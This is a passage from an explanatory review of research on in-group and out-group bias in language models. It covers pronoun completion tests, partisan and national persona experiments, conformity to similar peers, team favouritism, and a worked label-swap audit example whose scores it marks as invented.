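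In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the paper, Savcisens (2025) considers it likely that the models learned these prejudices from their training data. The resemblance to web text is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Hu and colleagues tested it more directly by training models further on partisan tweets, which increased both solidarity and hostility. Within the same model family, larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

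### Smaller gaps in chat models

Most of the 28 instruction-tuned models that received the longer prompt had smaller gaps. GPT-4 scored 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility, which means no detectable difference between "us" and "them", although the 95% confidence interval for hostility is wide (0.71 to 1.42). Hu and colleagues' results for each model show solidarity at a significance level of 0.001 in 13 of the 28, and hostility at that level in only two, both versions of Dolly 2.0, an early open chat model. Instruction-tuned models seem to keep some of the warmth about "us" but lose most of the extra negativity about "them".

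The training may not account for all of this difference, because the prompt had changed too. The same model, Google's Gemma-7B-IT, had a hostility score of 8.66 with the bare opening and 1.27 with the longer prompt. The solidarity score of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell from 2.61 to 1.29. However, changing the prompt did not always narrow the gap. The solidarity score of Google's text-bison rose from 0.96 to 1.54.

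Hu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same bare opening. Across three pairs of model families, the tuned versions showed about as much solidarity but less hostility, with a hostility odds ratio about a quarter lower. Hu and colleagues also looked at preference tuning, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Preference-tuned models scored lower on both measures than the corresponding base models, but only the preference-tuned models had received the longer prompt, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the tuning.

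### "We" and "they" in real conversations

People do not normally prompt a chatbot with only two words, so Hu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations to see whether the pattern also occurs in ordinary use. WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 different models. The researchers extracted all 25,395 sentences that began "We are" or "They are" and analysed the users' sentences separately from the models'.

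Taking the two collections together, the odds of a positive sentence were 80% higher for "We are" in the models' text and 86% higher in the users' text. The odds of a negative sentence were 57% higher for "They are" in the models' text and 158% higher in the users'. Hu and colleagues also give odds ratios for each collection:

| Who wrote the sentences | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
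| Users in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Models in LMSYS | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users in LMSYS | 1.55 | 3.08 |

Users showed more hostility than models in both WildChat and LMSYS, by more than chance would explain. The results for solidarity were less consistent, with users scoring higher in WildChat and models scoring higher in LMSYS.

The ChatGPT figures are higher than one might expect. The WildChat conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-4 showed no gap in the controlled test. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may respond to bias in what users write, or that the effects of tuning may weaken over a long conversation. A simpler explanation is that people ask for different things. Someone who wants text for a company's website will get a sentence like "We are proud to serve our customers" from almost any model, and someone who wants a thriller will get some sentences about villains.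 The conversations were not an experiment, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

### Five newer models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge

Prama and colleagues gave the two openings to five newer models in December 2025. They also had the models write as liberals and conservatives, but the results here are for the default setting, with no political identity. They had GPT-4.1 rate each sentence from 0 (no us-versus-them bias) to 100 (the maximum), instead of labelling it positive or negative. A model's solidarity score is the average rating of its "We are" sentences, and its hostility score is the average for its "They are" sentences.

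| Model | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.83 | 45.21 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.79 | 60.53 |
| Grok-3.0 | 69.59 | 60.43 |
| Gemma-2.0 | 60.20 | 63.25 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.06 | 63.59 |

Prama and colleagues report that solidarity generally exceeds hostility, as it tends to in people. That is true of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Grok, but Gemma and Llama scored higher on hostility than on solidarity. Prama and colleagues also state that every model except DeepSeek showed hostility, even though DeepSeek's hostility score is higher than those of Grok and GPT-4.1. The paper gives no cut-off that would explain this.

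The scores are hard to believe. In the paper's examples of the scale, "We are smarter and more moral than those who oppose us" rates 80. With no political identity assigned, GPT-4.1 averaged 84.83, which would mean that its typical "We are" sentence was more biased than that. "They are always trying to undermine our progress" rates 55 for hostility, and four of the five models averaged more than 60. Yet the paper describes the models' default "They are" sentences as non-political, and its examples include people decorating a room with seashells and several descriptions of beautiful creatures.

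The instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1, may be part of the problem. They begin with the claim that the sentence "expresses opinions toward social or political groups", which is false of a sentence about seashells and could lead the judge to look for a rivalry where there is none. Elsewhere in the study, the judge gave the maximum score of 100 to "We are advocates for evidence-based policymaking and scientific progress", which mentions no opponent. The scores may still be useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how biased any one model is.

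Even comparisons between models are uncertain where GPT-4.1 is involved, because the sentences it rated included its own. It gave its own sentences the highest solidarity score and the lowest hostility score of the five models. Those scores could be accurate, or they could reflect how GPT-4.1 rates text in its own style. Prama and colleagues chose it because its ratings were the closest to human ones on a sample of 500 sentences, with an average difference of 12.6 points. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a consistent tendency to rate one model's sentences too high or too low would not. The sample contained 100 sentences from each model, so the researchers could have checked for this by reporting the error for each model separately. They could also have repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was nearly as close to the human ratings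 (14.6 points) and was not one of the five models tested.

Prama and colleagues also scored the sentences without relying on a judge, using a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). "They are" sentences scored 0.47 points lower on average than "We are" sentences. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier results and is better evidence for the newer models than the 0–100 ratings are.

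### The test in Chinese

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, adapted the test for ten Chinese models, five base and five instruction-tuned. They used eight pairs of openings, including "We believe" and "They believe", and labelled the sentiment of each completion by majority vote of three classifiers. The majority label matched the human label for 83.5% of a sample of 200 sentences.

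Like the English models, nearly all the models produced more positive sentences about "us" and more negative sentences about "them". But many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30% of "they" sentences are positive, an odds ratio of 1.2 means that about 34% of "we" sentences are, a difference readers would be unlikely to notice. The base models had larger gaps, mainly because of hostility, and the instruction-tuned models were generally more balanced.

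Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity, using a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Sentences about "them" scored higher in nearly every model, but the difference was tiny, typically 0.01 to 0.04. Instruction tuning did less to remove this gap than to remove the gap in sentiment.

The researchers then added 240 named groups to the openings, as in "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". The groups included 45 nationalities and 29 regional groups, but no political parties or sports teams. They reported sentiment results for only one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its odds ratios were typically above 1.4 for nationality, race and gender, and close to or below 1 for ethnicity and level of education. The paper's conclusion contradicts this by listing education among the categories with the strongest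 bias. A single average for "us" and "them" can therefore hide large differences between kinds of group.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite of the English result in 4,079 Chinese sentences from real conversations in WildChat. ChatGPT's sentences showed clear solidarity and hostility, but the users' sentences showed no significant sign of either. Only 493 of the sentences came from users, so the users' figures are imprecise, and Liu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that chatbot users are generally more hostile than chatbots.

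### What else changes with the pronoun

"We are" and "They are" form a counterfactual prompt pair, but the two phrases differ in more than the group they refer to. On the web, companies, charities and schools use "We are" to introduce themselves, usually in flattering terms, to attract customers or donors whether or not they have a rival. "They are" can refer to things other than people, such as shoes, tablets or tropical fish. Advertising alone could therefore make sentences about "us" more positive, even if no writer on the web felt loyalty to a group.

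Many of the models' sentences don't clearly express solidarity with an in-group or hostility toward an out-group. GPT-2 wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which could come from a company's website. Another model's sentence about living through a time of social change uses "we" for everybody, so there is no out-group. A third sentence apologizes to customers for an inconvenience. The classifier marked it negative, so it counts against solidarity even though an apology isn't an attack on one's own side. In the Chinese study, one model wrote that "they" are often seen as thieves or swindlers, which could be an insult or the start of a complaint about prejudice.

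The comparison with human text shows that models reproduce the difference between "We are" and "They are" sentences. It does not show that group loyalty causes the difference in the models or in the human text, because the human sentences come from the same web pages and have the same mixture of uses.

Hu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They used a statistical method to sort sentences from 51 models into 60 topics, based on which words occurred together. The topics of "We are" and "They are" sentences differed significantly. The researchers then added topic to the regressions, in effect comparing sentences on similar subjects. Of the 51 models, 44 still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility, with average odds ratios among those models of about 2 for solidarity and 2.34 for hostility.

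This is good evidence that a difference in subject matter is not the whole explanation, though it seems to be part of it, at least for hostility. With topic included, OPT-13B's hostility score dropped from 2.00 to 1.48 and Llama 2-7B's from 3.87 to 2.36. Sorting short sentences into topics is also imprecise, and a topic such as business would not separate a company praising itself from a customer describing its products.

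Hu and colleagues also repeated the sentiment analysis with ten alternative methods and found broad agreement. They tried other openings, such as "We often" and "They often", with similar results. The most useful of these is "They believe", because its subject must be people or something like people, not objects such as shoes and tablets. It answers the objection about objects better than the topic analysis does, but it doesn't answer the objection about advertising, since "We believe" is as common in company brochures as "We are".

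When Hu and colleagues placed the openings at the end of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, the balance between solidarity and hostility changed. All the base models they tried showed much more hostility than solidarity, and some showed less solidarity than before. The researchers suspected that the conversations contained negative remarks about other groups. If so, the test partly measures the effect of the text before the pronoun, and a model has no single fixed level of solidarity or hostility.

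The Chinese pronouns show more directly that "they" carries information beyond out-group membership. Written Chinese has one form of "they" for men, mixed groups and groups of unspecified gender, and another for groups of women. Liu and colleagues found that several models, especially base models, wrote more toxic sentences after the feminine form. Out-group membership cannot explain this difference, because both forms mean "not us" to the same degree.

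For politics and sport, the biggest limitation is that the standard openings name no party or team. Hu and colleagues also tried "As Republicans, we are" and "As Republicans, they are", along with versions for Democrats, women, men and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those with no group named, but they ran this check only on the smallest version of GPT-2. Also, in "As Republicans, they are", "they" most naturally refers to the Republicans. The pair therefore compares Republicans speaking about themselves with somebody else speaking about Republicans, and neither opening is about Democrats. The Chinese study has the same problem with its 240 groups. An opening such as "As Republicans, we think Democrats are" would make clear who is speaking and who the rivals are.

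None of these studies applies the test to sport. A sporting version would need careful design, because a model that reproduced fans' complaints about their own losing team would score low on solidarity.

The pronoun test also cannot detect partisan asymmetry. A model that writes positive sentences whenever "we" seems to mean Democrats could have the same odds ratio, 1.93, as a model that does so whenever "we" seems to mean Republicans.

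## Models told to speak as a partisan, a national or a team member

A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a member of a stated group, whereas the opening "We are" leaves the group unspecified. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a conservative, "we" should mean conservatives and "they" will usually mean their opponents. Some hostility is to be expected, since the user has asked for a partisan. Researchers can still check whether the persona resembles real members of the group, and whether it affects judgements that should not depend on group membership, such as the answer to an exam question.

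### Conservative and liberal personas

Prama and colleagues, whose default results for five models appear above, also told each model to consider itself a conservative or a liberal in American politics. Prama and colleagues asked for distinct, creative sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and GPT-4.1 again rated them from 0 to 100. These are the hostility scores:

| Model | No identity | Liberal | Conservative |
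|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3.0 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

The conservative persona scored higher for hostility than the liberal one in all four models, and the paper reports the same order for the fifth, Gemma-2.0. The gap is large for GPT-4.1 (18.6 points) and small for Llama-3.1 (3.3 points). But in all four models, hostility rises more from no identity to the liberal persona than from the liberal persona to the conservative one. Some of that first rise may only reflect a change of subject, because the "They are" sentences written with no identity were mostly not about politics.

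The liberal and conservative personas also used "they" in much the same way. Prama and colleagues turned the words around each "they" into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each persona, and measured the distances between the averages. Their averages were 0.13 apart, while each was almost 0.6 from the average when no identity was assigned. The words most closely associated with "they" included "hypocritical" and "intolerant" for both personas.

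The paper's other main finding, that liberal personas show more solidarity, is less certain. In the main experiment, the liberal persona scored 92.2 for solidarity and the conservative persona 76.3 in Llama-3.1. The scores were 85.5 and 81.4 in Gemma-2.0, and differed little in DeepSeek and Grok. But in the starting scores for a separate experiment on reducing bias, the conservative persona showed more solidarity than the liberal one in both a Gemma-2 model (92.7 against 88.3) and an older Llama model (93.4 against 79.1). The hostility result is somewhat more consistent. In the same starting scores, the conservative persona was about 18 points more hostile in the Gemma-2 model and level with the liberal one in the older Llama, though the liberal persona was about 2 points more hostile in GPT-2.

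All of these scores depend on what GPT-4.1 classifies as hostile. The word-happiness dictionary offers some independent support: on its scale from 1 to 9, the conservative sentences scored 0.25 points lower than the liberal ones. However, that figure combines sentences about "us" with sentences about "them". The conservative text also contained more words like "fighting", "violence" and "crisis", which can lower a sentence's score even when it discusses crime or defence without insulting anyone.

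In a further test, the prompt named the opposing side, and hostility rose by an average of 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones. Much of the increase came from DeepSeek, where hostility rose by 24.2% and 19.3%. It rose by less than 5% in GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1, though Llama's conservative persona was already at 94.7 and could not have risen by more than about 6%. The small increases suggest that "they" mostly meant political opponents even before the prompt named them. Even these increases may overstate the effect of naming the opponents, because the new prompt also asked for a sentence "targeting" liberals or conservatives, which is close to asking for an attack.

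Prama and colleagues found much lower scores in OLMoE, a small model whose developers have published its training data. Its hostility score was 12.7 with no assigned identity, 20.1 as a liberal and 22.1 as a conservative. They attribute the low scores to training data drawn only from factual and specialist sources, with no social media, but their list of those sources includes a general web corpus. OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and in how its developers trained it, so the comparison cannot show which difference lowered the scores.

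### Copies or caricatures of real partisans

Prama and colleagues did not rate any sentences by real liberals and conservatives, so their scores cannot show whether the personas copy people or caricature them. The congressional tweets suggest caricature. Democrats and Republicans in Congress expressed similar emotions about each other, and more joy than anger, whereas a persona's sentences about "them" average 87 out of 100 for hostility. But a legislator thanking a named colleague has reasons to be polite that do not apply to an anonymous "they", so ordinary voters are a better comparison.

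In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested for caricature by asking whether a model playing a Republican answers as a Republican would or as a Democrat imagines a Republican would. They had models answer surveys in which Americans had described their own party and the other one.

In one of these surveys, by the Pew Research Center, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, with answers ranging, for example, from "a lot more moral" to "a lot more immoral". Kang and colleagues define the hostility gap as the difference between the rating a party gets from its own members and the rating it gets from its opponents. A wide gap can come from members' warmth towards their own party as well as from opponents' hostility, so it does not show which party is more hostile.

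They simulated the respondents in three ways:

- **Short profiles.** Five base models received a person's party along with details such as age, race, education and income.
- **Long backstories.** A base model answered open-ended interview questions in the voice of one invented person, while a second model rejected answers that were garbled or contradicted earlier ones. The resulting life stories averaged about 2,500 tokens. The five base models then answered the survey as the people in these stories.
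- **Expert notes.** GPT-4o read notes on a backstory by models playing experts, such as a psychologist or a political scientist, and reasoned step by step about how the person would answer.

The table gives the hostility gap for each party, with the lowest and highest results where there were five models. It also gives Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

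| Respondents | Gap: Democrats | Gap: Republicans | d: Democrats | d: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
| Short profiles | 0.05–0.69 | 0.09–0.63 | 0.05–0.80 | 0.10–0.80 |
| Long backstories | 0.70–1.26 | 0.94–1.32 | 0.82–1.36 | 1.13–1.56 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes | 1.26 | 1.49 | 3.63 | 3.76 |

Models given short profiles were much less partisan than real people, the opposite of a caricature. Backstories brought them closer. GPT-4o came closest on the size of the gap, but its d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) was far too high because its simulated partisans varied only about half as much as real ones. For the Democratic gap, the standard deviation was about 0.74 (1.63 / 2.21) among real people and about 0.35 (1.26 / 3.63) among GPT-4o's respondents. The simulated partisans were no more extreme than real ones, and Kang and colleagues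 noticed that they rarely chose the most extreme answers.

GPT-4o's answers were similarly uniform in a survey about whether each party would undermine democracy for its own benefit. Its gaps were close to the human ones or somewhat larger (0.46 and 0.50, against 0.45 and 0.40), but its values of d were about twice as high.

Another survey asked people how they thought the other party had rated each side. People tend to exaggerate how extreme the other party's views are, and for Republicans the error was 1.18. With the same style of short question-and-answer profile, Llama 3.1 70B produced an error of −0.77, in the wrong direction, and Qwen2-72B produced one of 4.45, almost four times the human figure.

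Simulated partisans also seem too loyal. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) took real threads from the 2016 presidential campaign on two Reddit forums, one for Donald Trump's supporters and one for Hillary Clinton's. They removed a comment from each thread, gave GPT-4 the preceding discussion and the commenter's 2015 comments, and told it to write the commenter's reply. They also used GPT-4 to classify comments as for, against or neutral towards the forum's candidate.

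Of the real users' histories, 11.0% in the Clinton forum and 22.3% in the Trump forum opposed the candidate, but almost none of the generated comments did. The removed comments would be a fairer benchmark than the histories, since a critic in 2015 may have changed their mind by 2016, and most of the removed comments were neutral. Cirulli and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the real histories with invented ones. More than half of GPT-4's comments supported the candidate after a history of strong support, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate after a history of strong opposition, even though the prompt made the user's views clear.

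GPT-4 may have been matching the tone of the thread, which usually favoured the candidate, or its training may have made it less likely to attack a politician. Either way, a simulated forum would lack the arguments between members that real ones have. Cirulli and colleagues could not reliably tell generated comments from real ones by reading them, so a researcher who read a few samples would probably miss the problem.

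These results conflict less than they seem to with Prama and colleagues' very high hostility scores. Kang and colleagues' base models chose from fixed survey answers and GPT-4 replied to a particular thread, while Prama and colleagues asked for a creative sentence about "them" with no other context. The model then has to make that sentence sound conservative or liberal, and attacking the other side is an easy way to do it. How extreme a persona seems therefore depends heavily on the task. The chat models' more consistent fault is lack of variety, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a poll with simulated voters.

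### Agreeing with one side and rejecting the other

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, measured how an assigned party changes a model's opinions. They chose 12 statements from political compass tests, six that they classed as Republican values and six as Democratic ones. GPT-4o rated its agreement with each statement 100 times, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), first with no identity and then as a Republican or a Democrat. These are the averages:

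| Statements | No identity | As a Republican | As a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

Dong and colleagues define in-group bias as the rise in agreement with the persona's own side, and out-group bias as the fall in agreement with the other side. The Republican persona agreed 2.43 points more with Republican statements and 2.97 points less with Democratic ones. The Democratic persona agreed 0.41 points more with Democratic statements and 1.02 points less with Republican ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group bias.

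The scale explains much of the difference. With no identity assigned, GPT-4o scored 2.43 on the Democratic statements, so the Democratic persona could rise by only 0.57 before reaching the maximum, and it rose by 72% of that. On the Republican statements it could fall by 1.47, and it fell by 69% of that. The Republican persona moved 54% of the available distance towards its own side's statements and 55% of the available distance away from the other side's. Relative to the room available, each persona moved towards its own side about as much as away from the other.

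Brewer's distinction between favouring one's own group and hating another is about attitudes to people, whereas these results are about political positions. A Republican persona can oppose legalizing marijuana without expressing any opinion of Democrats.

Dong and colleagues found the opposite partisan asymmetry to Prama and colleagues. Their Democratic persona preferred its own side's statements by 5.38 points, while their Republican persona preferred its own by only 1.44. One likely reason is that GPT-4o started close to the Democratic position. Another is that some of the Republican statements are extreme, such as the claim that no one can feel naturally homosexual, which many real Republicans would reject.

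Because the Republican persona's averages are near zero, Dong and colleagues suggest that assigning a disfavoured identity can correct a model's political leaning. But the individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, so many of them must have been well away from the middle. A user who received one of those answers would not get a balanced view.

Besides the party label, the Republican prompt included a belief in fewer government services and the free market, and the Democratic prompt included a belief in more services. When Dong and colleagues used only the label or only the belief, they found the same pattern, but it was much weaker.

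### Rating the feelings of compatriots and foreigners

A persona's nationality can affect a model's ratings of how strongly other people feel. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave four open models 6,050 short accounts in which real people described events that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as sadness, pride or relief. The models rated the emotion's intensity from 0 to 100.

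Hou and colleagues independently varied the identities of the perceiver (the persona that the model adopted) and the experiencer (the person in the story). For example, a model might play a person from Ukraine and rate the sadness of a person from Russia after repeated job rejections. In another run, the job rejections were the same but the experiencer was also from Ukraine. They did this with every pairing of 21 nationalities, and also with racial or ethnic groups and religions.

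The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair over all the events and converted the averages to standard deviations from the overall mean. The empathy gap is the average for same-group pairs minus the average for different-group pairs. A positive gap means the model predicted stronger feelings for members of the persona's own group. Averaged over all the categories and prompts, the gap was 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B.

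The size of these gaps is hard to judge in standard deviations, but the paper gives enough detail to convert some of them back to the 100-point scale. With the standard prompt, the nationality gap in Llama-3.1-8B was 2.40 standard deviations of 12.25 points each, or about 29 points, which is very large for two people who have had exactly the same experience. Llama-3.1-70B, a bigger model from the same family, had a nationality gap of only 0.33 standard deviations, and the gap was slightly negative with one of the other prompts.

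The smaller Llama's gap may not be entirely due to a lack of empathy. When the researchers told the model to keep strictly to its persona, the gap rose to about 74 points and the average rating over all pairs fell from 44 to 21. It seems unlikely that a model playing a French person had learned that people from most other countries barely feel anything. Because the accounts were in the first person, the model may have treated a narrator from another country as a conflict with its assigned identity. When the researchers rewrote the accounts in the third person, the gap was only about 17 points, which partly supports this explanation but is still substantial.

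The lowest rating from Llama-3.1-8B came when a Palestinian persona rated the feelings of an Israeli, and a Ukrainian persona also gave low ratings to a Russian. Hou and colleagues think the model is reflecting the conflicts between these countries. But the Palestinian persona gave low ratings in general, so its relationship to Israelis can explain only part of its low rating for them.

Hou and colleagues did not ask people from the 21 countries to rate the same events, so the gaps could be smaller or larger than those of real people. Prama and colleagues' scores also lack a human benchmark. The clearest practical risk is in mediation or customer support, where a model playing a local representative might take a foreigner's complaint less seriously.

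### Accepting an answer because of who gives it

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with personas would give up a correct answer to an exam question to agree with somebody like themselves. The researchers gave a model a short description of an invented American as its persona, then described six other characters, ranging from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". They treated the three most similar characters as the in-group and the other three as the out-group, rather than defining the groups by party, nation or team.

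Each trial went as follows:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question on its own.
2. It then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, along with a description of each. The order was random.
3. It chose a final answer.

In the basic version, the two peers gave different wrong answers. The researchers looked at trials in which the model had been right on its own. They defined the "tribe coefficient" as how often the model switched to the similar peer's answer minus how often it switched to the dissimilar peer's. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the coefficient was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers were about equally similar to the model's persona and 20.8 when one was nearly identical to it and the other was unrelated. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, it reached 48.5 on a set of reasoning puzzles.

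Lei and colleagues then let one of the peers be right. These are GPT-4o's final scores on MMLU-Pro:

| Who gave the right answer | Peers about equally similar | Near copy and unrelated peer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither peer | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| The less similar peer | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| The more similar peer | 72.9% | 87.0% |

When the peers were about equally similar, a correct answer helped about the same amount whichever peer gave it. When one was a near copy and the other was dissimilar, a correct answer raised the score by 34 points if it came from the near copy and by 5 if it came from the dissimilar peer.

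The difference was smaller when only one peer was present. GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer from a similar peer 38.3% of the time and from a dissimilar one 30.8% of the time. Much of the effect therefore seems to arise when a model has to choose between two people, as participants in the minimal group experiments did.

This pattern may arise because the model is predicting what its character would say, which is a simpler explanation than Lei and colleagues' account of tribal loyalty overriding accuracy. The prompt assigns the model a character and then shows that an almost identical character chose option A, which is good evidence that the model's own character would choose A too. The researchers' other results do not rule this out. Hiding the peers' descriptions brought the coefficient close to zero, but it would also have removed that evidence. The most effective of three remedies was an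 instruction to keep the persona but judge facts objectively, which amounts to telling the model that its character's likely opinion doesn't matter.

The effect is a problem on either explanation, especially because it tended to be stronger in subjects where GPT-4o needed more help. Across 57 subjects, the model's tribe coefficient had a correlation of −0.70 with its unaided accuracy. If a developer gave agents political personas and had them check one another's facts, a Republican agent might too readily accept a fellow Republican's mistake. Lei and colleagues did not test party labels, so the size of that effect is unknown.

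### Whether arbitrary teams are enough

A model could favour a party or nation because of something it has learned about that particular group. Assigning the model to an arbitrary team rules this out. Arbitrary teams are also the closest these persona experiments come to sport, since none of them asked a model to speak as a supporter of a real club.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into teams with names such as Blue and Gold and had each agent divide ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Fifteen of the models were from OpenAI and three were Anthropic's Claude models. Chen measured favouritism as the team-mate's points minus the opponent's, so an agent that gave its team-mate eight points and the opponent two scored 6.

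In twelve of the OpenAI models, the team label alone produced favouritism of more than 3 points, with a median of about 6. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2. Chen therefore attributes the larger figure mostly to a task in which agents give up nothing by being generous. That is a fair warning about how agents will behave when they have something to lose, but the teenagers in the original minimal group experiments also received none of the money they divided, so the version in which agents could not keep points is the closer match to the human result.

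Not every model favours its own team when the teams are arbitrary. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, even after ten rounds of play. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history in which each team had favoured its own members. A model that splits points evenly when given only team labels may therefore not do so once it has seen others favour their own teams.

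In most of the other models, the behaviour agents had seen also affected favouritism more than their team label did once giving left the agent with less. Ten rounds of play increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When agents were given invented histories, favouritism was close to zero if the teams had treated each other fairly, and reversed if the agent's own team had favoured the other side. Chen concludes that the agents conform to behaviour they have observed. If so, personas based on real parties and clubs may show more favouritism than the Blue and Gold personas do, because the models' training text contains many examples of partisans and fans favouring their own side.

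The word "team" may make a difference. When Chen replaced "group" with "team" in the version where giving was free, the effect of the label reached the maximum of 10 points in two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Researchers comparing sporting identities with political ones would need to use the same wording for both.

Arbitrary labels can also change whose answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 open models that they belonged to Group Blue and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without groups, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. They switched 16.4% of the time when the seven belonged to Group Blue and 4.2% when they belonged to Group Green. Sharing a group therefore increased switching only slightly, while belonging to different groups reduced it much more. In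 a similar experiment with people that they cite, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, a large change in both directions.

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the effect shrank. They adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time with no groups, 8.0% when it came from their own group and 4.8% when it came from the other.

Standard audits could easily miss all of this, because most question a model on its own, with no groups present. Even a test that included Soffer and colleagues' groups could mislead if it counted only correct answers. The majority in their experiment was always wrong, so a model that distrusted Group Green would get more questions right and appear to have improved.

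A log of agents' actions can be just as uninformative. In the free version of Chen's task, every agent gives away ten points each round. If the log records the amounts but not who received them, an agent that gives everything to its own team looks the same as one that divides the points equally. To find the difference, an auditor would have to record each recipient's group and repeat the test with the group labels hidden.

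## Swapping the name of a party, nation or team

Persona prompts test how a model writes as a member of a group. To test how it writes about a group, researchers can assign it no side and use a label swap, a counterfactual prompt pair in which only the name of the party, nation or team changes. The models that favoured an arbitrary Blue team were given only a label, whereas swapping real names can reveal what a model has learned about those groups.

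### How to measure the effect of a name

Suppose a researcher has several prompts, each in a version that names group A and a version that names group B. Each output gets a score, such as how critical it is on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effect of the name is the average difference between the two versions:

Effect = (1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

Here n is the number of prompts, Aᵢ is the mean score of the outputs when prompt i names group A, and Bᵢ is the mean score when it names group B. The symbol Σ means the sum of the differences over all prompts. If a prompt mentions both groups, the researcher swaps their names.

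A single output for each version is not enough, because a model's word choice is partly random. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to zero does not always remove it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models label political statements ten times each at temperature zero. Two Llama models gave nearly the same labels every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with itself was only 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

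The order in which names or answers appear can also matter. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which models' answers to political surveys depended on the exact phrasing. Even changing "agree or disagree" to "disagree or agree" can produce a different answer. Researchers should therefore use each order equally often and write the prompt in several ways so that the result does not depend on one wording.

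Graders should not know which group an output describes, because their own bias could be mistaken for the model's. Placeholders like the "@Doe" in the congressional tweets help hide the group, but nicknames and the names of leaders and stadiums also have to be removed.

Finally, a comparison of two names cannot show whether a model is harsh to one group or kind to the other. For that, researchers need a baseline version with anonymous labels, such as "Party A" and "Party B".

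### A worked example with invented scores

A researcher might ask a model to turn notes into a 100-word match report. According to the notes, about 30 Arsenal fans threw plastic bottles at Tottenham fans in the 70th minute, stewards moved them away and nobody was hurt. In the swapped version, Tottenham fans throw the bottles at Arsenal fans. In the anonymous version, fans of Club A throw them at fans of Club B.

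The researcher words the notes in four ways and collects 50 reports for each version of each wording, or 600 in all. A grader who sees only placeholders then rates how harshly each report describes the fans who threw the bottles, from 0 to 10. The incident and all the scores are invented:

| Wording | Arsenal fans throw | Tottenham fans throw | Difference | Club A fans throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
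| 1 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.1 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.95 | 5.40 | 0.55 | 5.35 |

The estimated effect is 0.55 points. Using only the third wording would have produced an effect twice as large, and using only the fourth would have produced almost none. The differences vary so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, so four wordings are too few to show that the model treats the two sets of fans differently in general. The researcher needs more wordings, since collecting more reports for the same four would not help much.

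Reports are 0.60 points harsher than the anonymous baseline when Arsenal fans throw the bottles, and only 0.05 points harsher when Tottenham fans do. If a larger test gave the same averages, leniency towards Tottenham's bottle-throwers would not explain the difference. Reports might be harsher when Arsenal fans are the throwers, or when Tottenham fans are the victims. The researcher could find out by naming one club at a time, for instance by having Arsenal fans throw bottles at fans of Club B.

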